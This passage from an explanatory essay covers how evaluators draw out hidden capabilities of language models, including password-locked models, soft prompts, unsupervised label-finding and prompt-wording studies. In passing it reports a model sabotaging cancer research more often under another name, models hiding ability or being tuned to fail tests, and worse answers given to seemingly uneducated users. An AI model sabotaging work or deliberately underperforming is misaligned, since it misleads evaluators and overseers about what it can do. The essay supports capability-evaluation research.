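This training also used prompting. To get answers that explained the values behind them, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, telling the model, for example, to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They then deleted the instructions and trained the model on the answers. Lampinen and colleagues similarly trained a model on conclusions it had drawn in context. In both cases, the model could already produce the better answers when the prompt contained the right text, and training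 taught it to do so without that text.

Kutasov and colleagues compare kinds of training, so their results don't show how well the same reasons would have worked in a prompt. They did find that the prompt still mattered after training. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

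## How evaluators measure what prompting leaves hidden

AI companies, government institutes and independent groups test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They need to know the best a model can do, because other people may later find better prompts. Their work also helps anyone who wants to know whether a prompt failed because the model lacked an ability or because the prompt didn't bring it out.

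### Why a score is a lower bound

Greenblatt and Roger distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. It follows that

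best score with any reasonable prompt ≥ score with the prompt you tried

A high score can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a model that scores low may still have it. The definition is hard to apply to some prompts, such as the winning A::B prompts, which supplied a method but relied on the model to carry it out.

Here is an invented example. An evaluator wants to know whether a model can judge strings from a new grammar, and tests it on 200 fresh strings, half of them valid:

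| What the evaluator does | Score |
|---|---|
| States the rules and asks for "yes" or "no" | 54% |
| Adds ten worked derivations | 66% |
| Adds a scaffold that lets the model write and run programs | 97% |
| Fine-tunes the model on 500 other strings, then uses the plain prompt | 81% |

Guessing would score 50%, give or take about 3.5 points, so an evaluator who stopped at the plain prompt would probably conclude that the model can't do the task. The derivations show that the model can do at least part of the task unaided. If real users will be able to run code, 97% is the relevant figure. The 81% is harder to interpret because 500 strings contain a lot of information about the grammar, so training may have taught the model something new.

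Guidelines by METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, give evaluators several reasons to look for the highest score a model can reach. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, other people can fine-tune the model. Even if the weights stay secret, users of a popular model will try far more prompts than any evaluator can. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail particular tests while keeping most of its underlying ability.

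A model can also perform below its ability without anyone intending it. Greenblatt and Roger cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### How much a better setup can add

*Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report claims about models' abilities, argues that a claim that leaves out the elicitation method "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". Results can differ greatly between configurations, but estimates of the difference vary.

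In an early case study, METR (2024) compared agents built on several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mix of fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the agents' success by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to a summary by the news site PulseAugur. METR's changes to the prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant. *Frontier Lag* credits METR with showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but these figures support only the claim that the two matter about equally.

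The small gain from prompts and tools is weak evidence that little capability remained hidden. METR thought others could probably do significantly better, especially with access to the weights. More recently, better scaffolds greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research that found gains comparable to those from using 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

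### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Password-locked models avoid this problem, because the score with the password shows how much there is to find. Researchers can then measure how much of it a method recovers without the password:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

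If a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, a method that raises the lower score to 46% has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

Greenblatt and Roger tested this on models with about 7 billion weights. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each demonstration contains so little information. The right choice among four options gives the model at most 2 bits, while a whole program shows it in detail what a good answer looks like.

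One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so this recovery must be elicitation. It also spread to other subjects, which supports this. Fine-tuning on one group of exam questions usually unlocked the others, and fine-tuning on either programming or mathematics could unlock both. This sometimes worked even when each subject had its own password.

However, when the models had to explain what was wrong with a program, fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought them up to their performance with the password. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their full ability, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this result weakens Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an older Claude. When a model is better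 at a task than any available demonstrator, good demonstrations may not exist.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining faults, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever got an answer right.

The study doesn't give a comparable recovery rate for prompting. Every prompt for the exam questions included one correctly answered example, and the models still did badly without the password. But the researchers had trained them to do so. They consider these models a poor test of prompting in general because they made no special effort to make the models resist other prompts.

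These recovery rates are probably too optimistic for abilities that are hidden by accident. The researchers had first trained each model to do its task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, very small models that had been locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

### Soft prompts as a measure of distance

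A person who searches for a prompt has to guess which words might work. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, replaced the guessing with optimisation:

1. Insert a few vectors into the model's input, in place of words.
2. Run the model on examples of the task and measure its loss.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the vectors would affect the loss.
4. Change the vectors slightly to lower the loss, leaving the weights alone, and repeat.

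Nordby then uses the number of vectors as a measure of how far the model is from the behaviour:

distance = smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a chosen target

The behaviour is easy to reach if one vector is enough and hard to reach if the model needs hundreds. If no number of vectors works, input alone may not be able to produce it. When there is no obvious target, Nordby looks for the point at which adding vectors stops helping.

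The experiments used small models from the Pythia family. The table gives the loss on new examples for the model with 410 million weights, except for chess, where it had 160 million:

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token word | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Find a path across a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
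| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The measure gives sensible results at the extremes. Very few vectors are enough to make the model repeat a word, because language models repeat patterns readily. No number of vectors made it better at predicting ordinary text, which it had spent its whole training learning to do.

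In chess, the loss kept falling slowly, to 0.910 with 1,024 vectors, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors mostly improved surface features, such as the way moves are written. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean that the model is closer to having the ability being tested, so an evaluator should also check what the model can do.

A long soft prompt might also add information instead of drawing out what the model already knows. Each vector contains hundreds of numbers, and the optimiser adjusted the chess vectors using about 28 million tokens of games. Hsu and Lai's theorem about untrained networks showed that such vectors can in principle hold a great deal of information.

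The optimisation used in this method can fail to find a solution that exists, so a measured distance may be longer than the true one. Nordby's argument that a model can't hide features of its workings from the method, because the same kind of optimisation trained it, is therefore too strong. On the path-finding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, although a longer prompt should be able to do at least about as well. Nordby also ran out of computing power before most of the training had finished, and training was unstable, particularly for repetition.

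The method also requires access to the weights, so it suits developers and the evaluators they give access to. Even when it works, there may be no ordinary text with the same effect.

### Elicitation without human labels

Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires someone who can write good ones, and reinforcement learning requires someone or something that can recognise a right answer. The entrants in the Ancient Greek contest had neither. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method intended to work without either, called Internal Coherence Maximization. It trains a model on labels the model has produced itself.

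It looks for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the model has to mark these four claims true or false:

- A: Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- C: Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

A and B contradict each other, as do C and D. If the model sees that B is true, it should find it easy to predict that D is true as well, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. Marking B and D true and the others false therefore gets a high score:

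score = α × (sum of log p(label | its example, all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could make its labels easy to predict by marking everything true.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then repeats a cycle:

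1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the result if the score rises. If it falls, occasionally keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

Keeping some worse results early in the search helps it recover from a bad start. In one test, final accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

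Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels. They compared the results with those of the same models trained on the dataset's labels or on labels from GPT-4o:

| Task | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to arithmetic problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spot common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choose the better of two chatbot replies | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
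| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the first three tasks, a carefully designed prompt without examples often did no better than guessing. The model evidently had the ability already, since its own labels brought it out without anyone supplying correct answers. On the blog posts, the method also scored far higher than human annotators, who scored about 60%. Some of the public test material may have been in Llama's training data, which would make the ability easier to bring out.

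The researchers also used the method to help train a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another Claude model scored it about as high on average as a version trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming.

The method can only find a concept that is already salient to the model, meaning one that it readily applies to the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had to choose the better of two poems without being told about this preference, and it did no better than guessing. It surely knows the word "sun", but it had no information that the word mattered.

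This test shows an outer limit, because no method could discover an arbitrary preference without some information about it. It doesn't show what happens in a case like the Greek accents, where the model has learned the rules but doesn't apply them on its own. The method might find the rules if applying them makes the labels more consistent, or it might settle on equally consistent labels that ignore accents. The method doesn't check whether the labels are true, so a consistent misconception could also score well.

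Wen, Ankner and colleagues also acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that the basic version of the method can't handle long inputs, because it works by putting many labelled examples into the context.

### How much the wording matters

Most users can't train vectors or weights, but they can reword a prompt. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested how much rewording helps on 198 difficult science questions with four options each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered every question 100 times with each version of the prompt. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

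Tone made a large difference on some questions. GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with "please" on one question and 63 points lower on another. These are the largest gaps, so they exaggerate the typical effect, but gaps this large in 100 attempts are very unlikely to be due to chance. Over the whole set, the increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so politeness gave GPT-4o no significant overall advantage.

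Telling the model how to format its answer had a more consistent effect, but only by strict standards. The table shows how many percentage points more of the questions each model passed with the format instruction than without it:

| What counts as passing a question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right all 100 times | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| Right at least 90 times | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Right more than half the time | +1.5 | −1.5 |

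The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. The instruction apparently made the models more reliable on questions they could usually answer, without enabling them to answer more questions.

Meincke and colleagues also report that neither model did significantly better than a random guess by the strictest standard, which requires answering a question correctly 100 times out of 100. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the 25% baseline is the expected score of someone who picks one option at random for each question and repeats it every time. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never meet the standard.

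Both models date from 2024 and don't reason at length before answering, so the figures may not apply to current models. The study still gives evaluators a reason to try several wordings when a test has only a few tasks, because the effects of tone average out over 198 questions but may not over five.

### What evaluators now advise

METR's guidelines divide a model's failures into three types and treat each differently:

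| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but count it if it recurs in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Choose either treatment |

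Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator should give the model basic fine-tuning, room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks before sorting its failures. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

The guidelines also cover missing information. If a model fails because it lacks information that would help on every task, such as the current date or an explanation of the tools, the failure is spurious and the information belongs in the prompt. If it needs a hint for one particular task, the failure is real. This rule keeps evaluators from giving the model answers, but it can also hide an ability. Claude Opus 4.6 knew the Greek accents but needed to be told about them, so its mistakes would probably count as real failures.

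For one safety threshold that METR helped draft, Beth Barnes of METR has said that evaluators should spend about $1,000 on computation for each task and count the task as passed if the model succeeds 10% of the time. A 10% success rate matters because people can try again. In 22 independent attempts, such a model has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²²).

The AI Security Institute's protocol covers similar techniques and adds rules for running the experiments. Researchers should start with a pilot study, compare results with a proper baseline and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. The institute also considers who might misuse a model, since a skilled group with plenty of computing power can elicit more than a beginner. Companies' safety policies can be vague about attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)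 gave one policy 75% on this point because it tied the elicitation effort to those resources without saying how large they were.

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score risks overestimating the model. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on 50 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 7 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average, which is 13 points too high because of luck.

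The remedy is to use separate questions for the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group that includes the UK and the US, recommends dividing the questions into three sets:

- two to five questions for looking closely at how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompt and settings
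- the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at until then

The percentages are only a starting point, since tuning doesn't require most of the questions in a very large test. The network also advises evaluators to report how much reasoning they allowed and to record every setting they tried. A model may do badly because the company hosting it has set it up wrongly, so evaluators should compare early results with published scores.

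### What a failed elicitation shows

If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its success rate with that setup is very likely below 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). The result does not establish how the model would perform with other prompts, scaffolds or training.

How much a failure should lower one's belief in a hidden ability depends on how often the method finds abilities that are there. Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability p that the model has the ability, and the method finds such an ability with probability r. If the method never reports an ability that is absent, then after a failure

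probability that the ability is there = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If the probability that a model has a hidden ability starts at 30%, a failed attempt to find it lowers that to about 26% if the method finds one hidden ability in five, and to about 8% if it finds four in five. A few casual prompts are probably closer to the first case. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations may be closer to the second, judging by the password-locked models, but nobody knows what share of accidentally hidden abilities a method finds. METR suggests trying the whole evaluation procedure on a password-locked model, which at least shows whether the procedure can find an ability known to be there.

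The pattern of failures also helps evaluators judge whether a model was elicited well. A capable model should solve nearly all the easiest tasks and fewer as they get harder, so METR treats failures on easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation. If a model does well on short problems and gets steadily worse on longer ones, as models did with the grammars, the setup is probably working and the model is reaching a limit. A tool or a better scaffold may still move that limit.

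An evaluator can therefore report what the model achieved with a stated setup and amount of effort. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to improve it. It recommends a safety margin for later improvements, which a developer doesn't have if it treats a failed search as proof that the model lacks the ability.
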